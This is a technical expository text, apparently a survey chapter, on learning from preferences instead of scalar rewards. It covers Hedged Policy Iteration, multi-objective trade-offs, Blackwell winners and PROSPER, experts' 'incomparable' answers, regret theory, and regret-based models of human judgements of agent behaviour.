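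The theorem also assumes that every stationary policy settles into a single recurrent set of states, which it keeps revisiting wherever it started. An agent that can cause permanent damage may violate this assumption. A careful policy never causes damage but can't undo it, so it has two recurrent sets, one of undamaged states and one of damaged states. Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest adding a small chance of returning to the starting conditions at every step. With a chance of 1%, damage lasts about 100 steps on average. Adding this chance satisfies the assumption, but an agent trained on such a model would underestimate the harm of an irreversible mistake.

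### A linear program with a Bellman equation inside

The standard linear program for a game has a variable for each deterministic policy, and 100 states with four actions each allow about 10⁶⁰ of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues use the frequencies as variables instead. Their program chooses x, a number h(s) for each state and a guaranteed margin κ to

maximise κ,

subject to Σ x(s, a) M((s, a), (s', a')) + Σ P(s'' | s', a') h(s'') - h(s') ≥ κ for every s' and a',

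where the frequencies x must balance, sum to 1 and not be negative. With |S| states and |A| actions, the program has |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints. For 100 states and four actions, this means 501 variables and 901 constraints.

The numbers h(s) serve as the rival's state values. Once x is fixed, the rival faces an ordinary decision process in which the quantity to minimize at each moment is the average margin by which it loses to x. The constraint is a Bellman inequality for that process, so no rival can push the average margin below κ, which is 0 at the solution.

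Finding an exact solution therefore takes polynomial time, as it does with a scalar reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues find this surprising because contests are more general than scalar rewards. The program still needs a list of every state, so it is useful for a small warehouse but not for a language model's conversations.

### Hedged Policy Iteration

For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI), which extends self-play from single responses to long sequences. Each round has four steps:

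1. Find the current policy's long-run frequencies.
2. Score each moment by its average margin against the policy's own moments.
3. Add up the expected scores that follow each action a in state s to get its value, Q(s, a).
4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where η is the step size, and rescale.

As in other self-play, the latest policy may keep circling, so HPI averages the frequencies over all rounds and returns the policy that produces the average. After K rounds, with a suitable step size, no rival can beat this policy by an average margin of more than

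4 M_max τ √(log |A| / K),

where M_max is the largest possible margin and τ grows with the time that policies take to settle into their long-run frequencies.

Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. With four actions, a largest margin of 1 and τ = 10, the bound is uninformative for the first 2,200 rounds and takes about 220,000 rounds to reach 0.1. Unlike the linear program, the theorem also requires that policies do not settle into a repeating cycle. The household robot violates this requirement if it always chooses C, because it then alternates between starting C and finishing it.

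### Thirteen control tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two neural-network versions of HPI on 13 simulated control tasks, most of them with episodes of up to 2,048 steps. One version, HPI-Clip, limits how much each update can change the policy. The researchers compared both versions with a baseline, SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. They trained each method ten times on each task with different random seeds and measured learning efficiency by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent does well early.

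They conclude that both versions are "significantly more learning-efficient" than SPO, because in 12 of the 13 tasks their 95% confidence intervals exceed or overlap SPO's. This criterion is too weak to support the conclusion, since a method exactly as good as SPO would also meet it, with overlapping intervals on almost every task. Meeting the criterion shows only that the new methods were clearly worse on at most one task. The paper's appendix gives stricter counts.

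| Method | Interval entirely above SPO's | Overlapping | Entirely below |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip | 9 | 3 | 1 |

These counts do support the claim for this set of tasks, since intervals rarely separate by chance.

The advantage probably has little to do with cycles, because in 11 of the tasks the margin was a difference between standard rewards. Each step's score is then its reward minus the policy's average reward, and Colaço Carr and colleagues show that HPI-Clip reduces to PPO, a common algorithm for scalar reward. SPO is built for comparisons of whole trajectories, so their version of it gave every step the trajectory's average score. These 11 tasks therefore mostly compare feedback on each step with feedback averaged over an episode. When the researchers averaged over more steps, performance fell in most tasks. The results may not apply to the original SPO, because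 the researchers built their version on PPO, whereas Swamy and colleagues used a different learning algorithm.

Only two tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, a robot arm was meant to trace a circle with its fingertip. In the other, a walking robot's posture counted as high, fast or stable. High beat fast, fast beat stable and stable beat high, so the best policy spent a third of its time on each. Both versions of HPI did clearly better than SPO on both tasks. To measure how far a policy was from optimal, the researchers trained a new rival to beat it. A rival that learns badly can make the policy look better than it is, but plots of the robots' behaviour showed the same trend. The researchers did not train an agent on a fitted scalar reward for either task, so the experiment does not show how much a designer would lose by using one.

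The results were similar when the agents learned from a preference model fitted to 100,000 comparisons. HPI was clearly ahead of SPO on ten tasks and HPI-Clip on nine. However, the verdicts came from the simulator, and the trajectories came from agents already trained on the true margins. A developer who starts with human judgements would have neither the simulator's verdicts nor trajectories from such agents.

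## Handling trade-offs between several criteria

A judge who prefers one trajectory to another has usually weighed several criteria, such as speed and safety. The designer can combine these criteria into one number, combine the verdicts that each criterion gives on a pair, or keep the criteria separate until the agent has to choose.

### Ways to combine two scores

Suppose a courier van can take three routes, which the firm scores from 0 to 10 on speed and safety. The motorway scores (10, 0), the back streets (0, 10) and the ring road (4, 4).

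The usual method is to add the scores with fixed weights. Suppose a van can take the motorway, which scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the back streets, which score 0 and 10, or the ring road, which scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety 1 - w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 - w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the ring road never has the highest total. A firm might still want that route if it wants its van to be neither dangerous nor useless. It could then score each route by the lower of its two values, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This score is also a scalar, so the problem comes from the fixed weights rather than from scalars in general.

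| Rule | What a point of safety is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The same amount of speed everywhere | Motorway or back streets |
| Sum of square roots | More when safety is low | Ring road |
| Smaller of the two scores | Everything if safety is the lower score, otherwise nothing | Ring road |
| Highest speed with safety of at least 3 | Everything below 3, nothing above it | Ring road |
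| Safety first, with speed to break ties | More than any amount of speed | Back streets |

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scalar reward is not enough* that fixed weights never favour an option where the Pareto front bends inwards. The Pareto front is the set of options that cannot improve on one criterion without losing on another. All three routes are on it, but it bends inwards at the ring road because the average of the other two routes is (5, 5). If the ring road scored (6, 6), any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would choose it.

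A scalar cannot always represent a strict priority like the one in the last row, but it can when the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10. In that case, 11 × safety + speed ranks the routes by safety first and then by speed, provided the firm does not also have to rank gambles between them.

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert prefer a smooth curve to a threshold, with diminishing credit for gains and rapidly growing penalties for losses. If a change of x on one criterion counts as 1 - e^(-x), a gain of 2 adds 0.86 and a loss of 2 subtracts 6.39, so the agent will not give up two points of safety for two of speed. On a toy problem with breakable bottles, their agent found a solution faster than an agent that first secured a minimum of safety and then maximised performance. They acknowledge that an agent with many criteria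 and a steep enough curve might never act, because every action makes something worse.

These rules also depend on how the firm scales its scores. Between routes scoring (4, 4) and (3, 9), the smaller-value rule picks the first. If the firm marks safety, the second score, out of 5 instead of 10, the scores become (4, 2) and (3, 4.5), and the rule picks the second. The scales therefore act as weights, even though nobody chose them for that purpose. Smith and colleagues list this calibration problem as an open question in the field.

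### Combining before or after averaging

If outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to decide whether to combine the criteria before or after averaging over the outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the van takes the motorway or the back streets, and the firm uses the smaller-value rule.

| Choice | Average scores | Combine each day, then average | Average over days, then combine |
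|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |

With fixed weights, it makes no difference whether an agent combines the criteria first or averages over outcomes first. For other rules, the right order depends on who bears the outcome. A patient has an operation once and gets one result, so it makes sense to combine the criteria first. A firm that cares only about monthly totals should average first, as the courier firm did with its limit on average complaints.

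The order also affects the case against fixed weights. If the firm averages first and the van may randomise, the ring road is a poor choice, because the coin toss is better on both criteria. Randomising fills in every non-convex part of the Pareto front. Equal weights then allow the coin toss but, as in the complaints example, do not select it uniquely.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that an agent whose reward is already combined can only follow the first order. They add that if the rule includes a threshold, a running total may pass it and later fall below it, so the designer has to wait until the end of the episode to give any reward, which slows learning. The agent also needs the running totals in its state, just as the patrol robot needed to remember its first corridor. Vamplew and colleagues ask why an agent that already has the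 totals should not learn from them directly.

### Whether scalar reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They accepted that agents have several objectives, but held that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them. They regarded methods for several objectives as special-case solutions that do not usually generalise. In response, Vamplew and colleagues argued that the vector is the general case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry.

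They also argued from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, company and relief from pain, on different timescales. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. This shows that brains use several signals, but not that they have to. A single reward that depends on the animal's state could also make pain the priority at one time and hunger at another.

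The main reply to Vamplew and colleagues is that any agent that acts must settle its trade-offs somehow. A reader of the essay by Smith and colleagues argued that if an agent computes a vector V and applies a combining function S, it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective S(V). Vamplew and colleagues concede that their agents also convert the vector to a scalar, but inside the agent rather than before the reward arrives. They recall Sutton telling them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

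The reply is correct when S is applied to each finished episode, because S(V) is then a scalar reward with memory and keeping the vector makes no new behaviour possible. It is less convincing when S is applied to averages over episodes, as the coin toss shows. It also leaves out what the agent learns during training. An agent trained with equal weights learns that the routes are worth 5, 5 and 4. If the firm then adopts the smaller-value rule, the agent cannot tell from these numbers which route to take, whereas an agent that stored both scores for each route can switch at once.

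Such an agent must have learned about routes it had no reason to take at the time. Vamplew and colleagues recommend learning the best policies for many possible rules at once, though they accept that this takes more computation. The same reader named two further advantages of a vector: people can inspect it, and they can change S while the agent is running. An agent with separate scores can report that turning left takes a few seconds longer and halves the risk of hitting someone.

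Fixed weights are also awkward to tune. Lowering the speed weight from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the van from the motorway to the back streets, and no weight produces an intermediate route. In their experiments on avoiding side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that on some problems, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely took much longer than tuning a multi-objective one.

### Better on two criteria out of three

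A judge who compares options in pairs may simply prefer whichever is better on more criteria, without combining scores. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that this habit can make a person's preferences circular. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners x, y and z, two at a time, telling them only how the three compared in intelligence, beauty and wealth. The scores below fit his description.

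| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and beauty, and z beats x on beauty and wealth. The preferences form a cycle even though every score is clear and x has twice the total of either rival.

Seventeen students, or 27%, made choices that formed this cycle. The count alone proves little, because May did not let students express indifference, and choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The direction of the cycles is better evidence, because all seventeen went the way the two-out-of-three rule predicts, whereas coin flips would have produced about as many in each direction.

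A designer can avoid such cycles by transforming the scores rather than the differences between them. Adding up the square roots of each partner's scores is safe, because each partner still has their own total. Counting wins can produce cycles because it turns every difference into +1 or -1. Exaggerating differences can also produce them. Suppose x's intelligence score is 3, so that all three totals are 6, and a judge squares each difference but keeps its sign. Comparing y with x gives -1 + 4 - 1 = 2 in favour of y. In the same way, z beats y and x beats z, so the cycle now runs in the opposite direction.

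### Why the minimax theorem fails for vectors

The designer can instead keep a separate win probability for each criterion. Each comparison is then a vector, and an option may win on one criterion and lose on another.

Suppose passengers always find driving policy A more comfortable and policy B quicker, and a tie counts as half a win. If a rival commits to a policy first, the agent can copy it and score 1/2 on both criteria. With one criterion, the minimax theorem then implies that some lottery over policies wins at least half the time against every rival. With these two criteria, no lottery guarantees that on both. An agent that chooses A with probability p wins only p/2 of the comfort comparisons against A, and only (1 - p)/2 of the speed comparisons against B. If the agent commits first, the most it can guarantee on both criteria is therefore 1/4, at p = 1/2.

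The theorem fails because it requires that a mixture of policies never do worse for the rival than the average of its parts, and here a mixture can. An agent that tosses a coin scores 1/4 on comfort and 3/4 on speed against A, and the reverse against B. Against an equal mixture of A and B, the agent scores 1/2 on both, which is worse for the rival than either policy alone.

### Blackwell winners

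The mathematician David Blackwell studied games with vector payoffs in 1956. He gave the player a target set of acceptable payoffs and asked whether the player's average payoff over many rounds could approach it. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, adapted the idea to a single choice. If P(π, π') is the vector of win probabilities of π against π', and S is the target set, a Blackwell winner is a lottery π that minimises

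the maximum over all π' of the distance from P(π, π') to S.

If the target is to win at least 40% of comparisons on each criterion, the best lottery over the two driving policies is a coin toss, which misses the target by 0.15. Another target in the paper requires at least 0.3 on each criterion and a total of at least 0.9, so a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on the other.

With a single criterion and a target of one half, the Blackwell winner is the maximal lottery. Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can also reproduce any fixed weights, while some Blackwell winners do not correspond to any informative choice of weights. For convex target sets, the designer can find the winner by convex optimisation. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of criteria and to the square of the number of options.

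A Blackwell winner need not depend on how many criteria agree. Suppose twelve criteria replace the twelve annotators in the running example, and each criterion has a target of one half. On a criterion that ranks A first, a lottery can only tie with A, and only when it draws A. A tie counts as half a win, so the lottery's win rate against A is half the probability it gives A. The same holds for B and C. The best lottery therefore gives each response 1/3, and its win rate is at least 1/6 on every criterion. The maximal lottery gave 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 because it counted how many criteria were on each side. Ignoring duplicates, as the Blackwell winner does, helps if a checklist repeats an item but hurts if five items support B for five separate reasons.

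### A test with simulated cars

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five driving policies on an empty road, a course with cones and a road with traffic. Fifty online participants compared every pair of policies, overall and on five criteria: less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. Policy C won the overall comparison and also won under all nine sets of fixed weights the researchers tried, including the average of the weights participants reported.

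Bhatia and colleagues chose two target sets before collecting the data, and these produced two mixtures, R1 and R2. R2 used policy E 65% of the time and C 31%. When 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies, 66% preferred R2 to C (one-sided p = 0.03), but 71% preferred C to R1. The result for R2 is weak evidence for the method, given that people preferred C to the other mixture. The method's success evidently depends on the target set, and the researchers leave open how to choose a good one.

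R2 also wasn't quite a lottery over policies, because the car drew a new policy every 18 time steps and passengers on an 80-step course saw a blend of several styles. If people judged a lottery by its average result, as the theory of maximal lotteries assumes, a mixture of C and other policies could not beat C, which had won overall. The preference for R2 may show that people value balance between criteria, as Bhatia and colleagues suggest, or that switching created a sixth driving style that people liked.

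### PROSPER

A language model has too many possible responses to enumerate, so training must find a Blackwell winner from samples. Zhang and colleagues, whose judge produced cycles even on single checklist items, developed PROSPER to do this. In their game, an adversary chooses both the criterion and the rival policy that make the trained policy look worst. An unrestricted adversary could make every policy look bad, and training one would require a second language model. They therefore give the adversary a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

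With this penalty, the best rival has a formula. If P_k(π, y) is the probability that the policy π beats response y on criterion k, the rival's probability of producing y is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(-P_k(π, y)/β). Substituting this into the game leaves a score for each criterion,

V_k(π) = -β log E[e^(-P_k(π, y)/β)],

where y is a response from the reference policy. Training then raises the lowest of these scores. When β is large, V_k is close to the average win rate against the reference policy, and when β is small, it is close to the win rate against the strongest reference response.

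For example, suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often. On accuracy, the trained policy beats the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. On brevity, it beats each with probability 0.55. Brevity therefore has the lower average win rate, 0.55 compared with 0.60 for accuracy. But with β = 0.1, the rival on accuracy produces the second response almost every time, which lowers the accuracy score to 0.37. The brevity score stays at 0.55, so training works on accuracy first.

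Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample responses to a prompt from the current policy and from the reference policy.
2. Have the judge compare them on every checklist item, and find the item with the lowest V_k.
3. Score each response by its win rate on that item against the reference responses, giving more weight to those that the rival would choose.
4. Adjust the policy by regression so that differences in log-probability match differences in these scores.

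The process trains only one policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's best version over T rounds approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, apart from an error that depends on how well the regression fits. In their experiments, they estimated the scores from only two samples per policy, so chance could easily decide which item looked weakest.

The PROSPER experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on real user prompts that each had their own generated checklist, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. The main baseline, RLCF, scores each response separately on every checklist item, then sums the scores using weights from another language model. Two simplified versions of PROSPER show which parts matter. One asks the judge for a single verdict on the whole checklist, and the other always uses the reference policy as the rival. The table gives results on two benchmarks,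 with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Method | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 37.1 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 22.8 | 26.2 |
| Single verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| Fixed rival | 47.6 | 51.2 | 25.1 | 34.8 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 26.0 | 35.8 |

PROSPER has the highest score in every column. The 7B version also won about two-thirds of its comparisons with RLCF when evaluated by the judge used in training. Its average across five other benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

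Most of PROSPER's gain is possible without handling cycles. When every response is compared with a fixed reference policy, its score on each criterion is its average win rate against that policy, and these scores cannot form a cycle. This version still achieves between 76% and 91% of PROSPER's improvement over the starting model. PROSPER's lead over RLCF may also come largely from pairwise judging, since RLCF scores responses one at a time. Judging each item separately made little difference to AlpacaEval at 7B but added 11 points at 3B.

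The size of PROSPER's lead over RLCF depends on which version of RLCF it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues call their reimplementation comparable to the version that RLCF's developers released, but on length-controlled AlpacaEval, the 7B reimplementation scored 17.2 and the released model scored 28.1. PROSPER scored 37.6, which is 20.4 points above the reimplementation and 9.5 above the released model.

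### Pairs that experts decline to rank

All of these methods assume that a judge can compare two options on each criterion separately. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) only requires an expert to give one of four answers about two trajectories: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Developers commonly discard pairs that an expert cannot rank, but this method keeps them because a refusal to choose can reveal that criteria conflict.

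They assume that each trajectory has a utility on each of d criteria. If δ is the vector of differences between the first trajectory and the second, each answer gets a score:

- First better: half the sum of the differences.
- Second better: minus half the sum.
- Equal: a constant α.
- Incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of the differences) + β.

The constants describe the expert, and β here is unrelated to the KL penalty. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. With one criterion and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next table uses two criteria with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.6.

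| Differences on the two criteria | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (4, -4) | 3% | 3% | 8% | 86% |
| (8, 0) | 63% | 0% | 3% | 34% |

The model separates indifference from incomparability, as the apple and banana example did. Improving the first trajectory by 1 on both criteria raises its chance of being clearly preferred from 17% to 40% if the two trajectories were equal, but only from 3% to 8% if the criteria conflicted. The last row shows a weakness of the model, because the expert calls the pair incomparable a third of the time even though the first trajectory is much better on one criterion and no worse on the other. This happens because the standard deviation increases when the differences are uneven, even if no criterion favours the second trajectory.

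Incomparable answers make the model harder to fit. If an expert cannot rank a pair, differences of (4, -4) and (-4, 4) fit the answer equally well, while their midpoint, (0, 0), fits it badly. Drago and colleagues prove that any model that behaves sensibly at the extremes has this problem when there are two or more criteria, so its loss is not convex and training can stop at a suboptimal solution. Their error bound for such a solution includes a term proportional to the share of incomparable answers, and more data does not remove this term. They give a method for finding the best fit with two criteria, but not with three.

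Even a perfect fit may not recover the criteria. The answers depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. With two criteria, this determines the rewards apart from which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three criteria, differences of (2, -1, -1) and (1.73, -1.73, 0) have the same sum and spread, so the expert answers both the same way, even though the first trajectory is worse on two criteria in the first case and on one in the second. Infinitely many sets of three rewards therefore fit the same answers.

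The policy that maximises the sum of the learned rewards also maximises the sum of the true ones, whatever the number of criteria. With two criteria, any policy that is best for some positive weights on the learned rewards is on the true Pareto front. With three, this holds only for weights close to equal, and otherwise the policy may fall short of the front by a bounded amount. Drago and colleagues say their guarantees become vacuous beyond three criteria.

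The designer also has to know the number of criteria in advance and be sure that "incomparable" means the criteria conflict. An expert may answer "incomparable" because the question was unclear or the video too short, and that answer would then count as evidence of a trade-off in the model. A separate "I can't tell" button would be a simple precaution. An expert who declines to rank two trajectories has not said which the agent should follow, so someone still has to choose a point on the Pareto front before the agent can act.

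## Comparing an option with what would have happened otherwise

An agent can judge an option by comparing its outcome with what another option would have produced in the same circumstances. People often do this. Someone who turns down a gamble and then learns that it paid out may feel worse than someone who never had the chance, even though both have the same amount of money. In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately the decision theorist David Bell, built this feeling into a theory of choice called regret theory.

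### Regret theory

Regret theory describes each option by what it pays in every possible state of the world. If X(s) and Y(s) are the outcomes of two options in state s, and P(s) is the probability of that state, a person prefers X to Y when

Σ P(s) φ(X(s), Y(s)) > 0,

where the sum runs over all states. The function φ(x, y) measures how glad the person is to have x when the other option would have brought y, and it changes sign when x and y swap places. If φ is a difference of utilities, this is ordinary expected utility. Regret theory assumes instead that large differences count for more than their size, so one regret of 2 hurts more than two regrets of 1. Squaring the difference and keeping its sign has this effect.

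The squared version accounts for the choices that Allais made famous. With payoffs measured in thousands of dollars, someone who takes a guaranteed $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 is ahead by 3 if the gamble fails and behind by 1 if it pays. The comparison is 0.2 × 9 - 0.8 × 1 = 1, which favours the guaranteed money. Suppose the choice is instead between a 25% chance of $3,000 and an independent 20% chance of $4,000. The probability is 0.20 that only the first pays, 0.05 that both pay, and 0.15 that only the second pays. The comparison is then 0.20 × 9 - 0.05 × 1 - 0.15 × 16 = -0.65, so the same person prefers the chance of $4,000.

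The reversal depends on the two gambles being independent. If a single event with a probability of 75% makes both pay nothing, and the person otherwise faces the first choice, the comparison is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the person prefers the $3,000 again. Each gamble has the same chance of paying as before, but their outcomes are no longer independent.

The statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from axioms about choices between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derives a form of regret theory from similar axioms, dropping transitivity and strengthening some of the others.

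### Three options with the same payoffs

An example shows why we have to give up transitivity. Three states are equally likely, and each option yields 1, 2 and 3 in a different order across those states.

| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The three options have the same expected utility under any utility function, because each option pays each amount with probability 1/3. A pairwise rule can still favor one option over another.

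| Comparison | Y against X | Z against Y | X against Z | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Better in more states | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Y over X, Z over Y, X over Z |
| Squared difference with its sign | -2/3 | -2/3 | -2/3 | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X |
| Any φ, with independent draws | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Y's payoff is 1 higher than X's in two states and 2 lower in the third. Counting the states in which each option does better favours Y, while adding up the squared differences favours X, so the two rules produce cycles in opposite directions. If we treat the states as voters who rank the options by payoff, the cycle produced by counting states is Condorcet's paradox again.

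The three comparisons in each row are equal because they all add up the same terms,

[φ(2, 1) + φ(3, 2) + φ(1, 3)] / 3.

This is the loop sum of φ over the three payoffs, divided by three. If it is not zero, the preferences form a cycle. The same construction works for any three outcomes, so a person who judges options this way can have transitive preferences across all options only if every loop sum is zero. By the additivity condition, φ is then a difference of utilities, and regret theory reduces to expected utility.

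This argument relies on averaging φ over the states. Bikhchandani and Segal claimed in 2011 that the result also holds for other continuous ways of evaluating the distribution of regrets, but *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (2024) disputes their theorem.

### Whether compared samples share their circumstances

The last row of the table shows how regret theory relates to Fishburn's theory. Fishburn's formula weights φ(a, b) by p(a)q(b), the probability of independently drawing a from one lottery and b from the other. Regret theory weights it by the probability that a and b occur together. Brandl and Brandt note that the two theories coincide when outcomes are independent.

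Drawing X, Y and Z independently removes the cycle among them because they have identical distributions, but independent draws from different distributions can still form a cycle. In the experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, the three dice are rolled independently, yet the first tends to beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.

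Transitivity is also less restrictive when draws are independent. With matched states it allows only expected utility, whereas in Fishburn's theory it allows a wider class that Brandl and Brandt trace to Chew (1983). In this class, a lottery's score is its expected utility divided by a positive weight averaged over the lottery's outcomes. Ranking lotteries by these scores can violate the independence axiom without producing cycles.

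A designer who collects comparisons must specify whether the two samples share their random circumstances. Suppose a courier firm tests two driving policies in a simulator, either in the same traffic or in independently generated traffic. If the firm scores the policies by average travel time, this choice affects only the noise in the estimated difference. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes for each policy and a correlation of 0.9 between their times in the same traffic, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 - 180 = 20, compared with 200 for separate traffic, so matched runs need a tenth as many pairs for the same precision.

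If the firm instead counts how often each policy is faster, the way their outcomes are matched can change the winner. If we know only that X and Y each score 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, we cannot tell which wins more often. The probability that Y beats X minus the probability that X beats Y could be anything from -1/3 to 1/3, depending on how their scores are matched.

The right way to sample depends on the purpose. If the three states are three customers and a firm is considering replacing X with Y, a matched comparison shows that two customers would gain a little and one would lose more. If X and Y belong to separate companies, and a random customer of one compares outcomes with a random customer of the other, independent draws describe that comparison.

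In *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, Bell considers decisions in which the joint probabilities of the options' outcomes are unspecified, and others in which people never learn what the rejected option would have brought. For example, a patient who takes one drug usually never finds out how the other would have worked, and may feel no regret. An agent that anticipates regret in such cases relies on its model of the alternative.

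### Regret against the best alternative

With more than two options, the agent must choose which rejected option to compare against. Sugden extends his axioms to this case by letting the preference between two options depend on what else is available. A common rule compares an option's outcome in each state with the best outcome available in that state. Each of the three options above then has regrets of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so they tie and the cycle disappears.

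This measure gives each option a single number, but the number depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent can choose only between X and Y, and then gains a third option, W, which yields 5 in state 1 and nothing in the other states. The table shows each option's squared regrets, summed over the three states.

| Menu | X | Y | W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 | 4 | | X |
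| X, Y and W | 17 | 13 | 18 | Y |

Adding W switches the agent's choice from X to Y, even though W has the largest regret and the agent does not choose it. W's payoff of 5 in state 1 makes X's payoff of 1 look worse than Y's 2. A designer who uses this rule must settle the set of options before computing any scores, and should expect the scores to change whenever the agent discovers a new action.

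### Advantage functions

Reinforcement learning already has a standard comparison between an action and its alternatives. The advantage of action a in state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected total from following the policy straight away. A positive advantage means that a is better than what the agent would have done on average.

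Suppose the expected total reward for a van at a junction is 10 if it takes the motorway and 6 if it takes the back streets, and its policy takes the motorway 75% of the time. V is then 9, and the advantages are 1 and -3, so training makes the motorway more likely. If the policy changes to always taking the motorway and the expected totals stay the same, the advantages become 0 and -4, but the gap between them is still 4.

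Subtracting V leaves the gap between two actions in a state unchanged, because both have the same V subtracted. Advantages in a given state therefore cannot form a cycle, even though each one compares an action with an alternative. In self-play on the annotators' preferences, by contrast, the order of the responses changed with the policy. Q and V are separate averages, so the advantage does not depend on whether the action and its alternative face the same random circumstances. Developers subtract V mainly to reduce noise, since doing so removes the part of the total reward that the action did not influence.

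If the agent acts as well as possible after the current action, Q and V become Q* and V*. The best action then has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage whose size is the regret of taking it. Unlike Loomes and Sugden's regret, this regret compares averages, so it doesn't require matching outcomes state by state.

### Do people judge behaviour by reward or by regret?

When people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual reward-learning model assumes that they add up the reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by how far the agent fell short of the best available play. If actions have predictable effects, a clip's regret is

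V*(start) - [rewards in the clip + V*(end)],

which is also minus the sum of the optimal advantages of its actions. Suppose each move of a delivery van costs 1, and a delivery pays 50 and ends the task.

| Clip of three moves | Reward collected | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight towards a customer ten moves away | -3 | 40 | 43 | 0 |
| Drives away from the same customer | -3 | 40 | 37 | 6 |
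| Delivers in three moves when one was enough | 47 | 49 | 0 | 2 |

If people judge the clips by reward collected, the first two are equally good and the third is far better, but only because its van started closer. If they judge by regret, a logistic model predicts that they will prefer the first clip to the second 99.8% of the time and to the third 88% of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with online workers, who first learned a delivery game and its rewards and then chose between pairs of short clips. The regret model predicted their choices better. Rewards fitted to the choices with that model also led to better policies.

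They also proved that the usual model can leave the reward undetermined even with unlimited data. One reason is that if every clip has three moves, adding 2 to the reward for each move adds 6 to every clip's total and changes no comparison. But it turns a penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1, and an agent rewarded for every move may never deliver the parcel. Under the regret model, such a change would alter V* and therefore people's choices, and Knox and colleagues proved that enough of these choices identify a reward equivalent to the true one.

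The regret model assumes that people know how well the agent could have played. This is plausible for a small game after some practice but less so for a robot with unfamiliar abilities. (Christiano made a similar complaint about absolute ratings.) Part of the model's success may come simply from counting the value of the state where each clip ends. When both clips start in the same state, V*(start) cancels, and the regret model only adds the value of the final state to the reward collected. People can notice that a van is now closer to the customer without working out the best route. A designer can therefore rely less on the assumption by showing clips that start in the same state.

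A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens when a designer assumes the wrong model. If people judge by regret and the designer fits a number to each step as if they judged by reward, the numbers estimate the optimal advantage. An agent can use them directly by taking the action with the highest number in each state. If the numbers are exact, it can also treat them as rewards, since the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less. But adding the same constant to every step's number doesn't change comparisons of equally long clips, so those comparisons can't determine the constant, and an error of +0.1 per step is enough to make an agent delay finishing.

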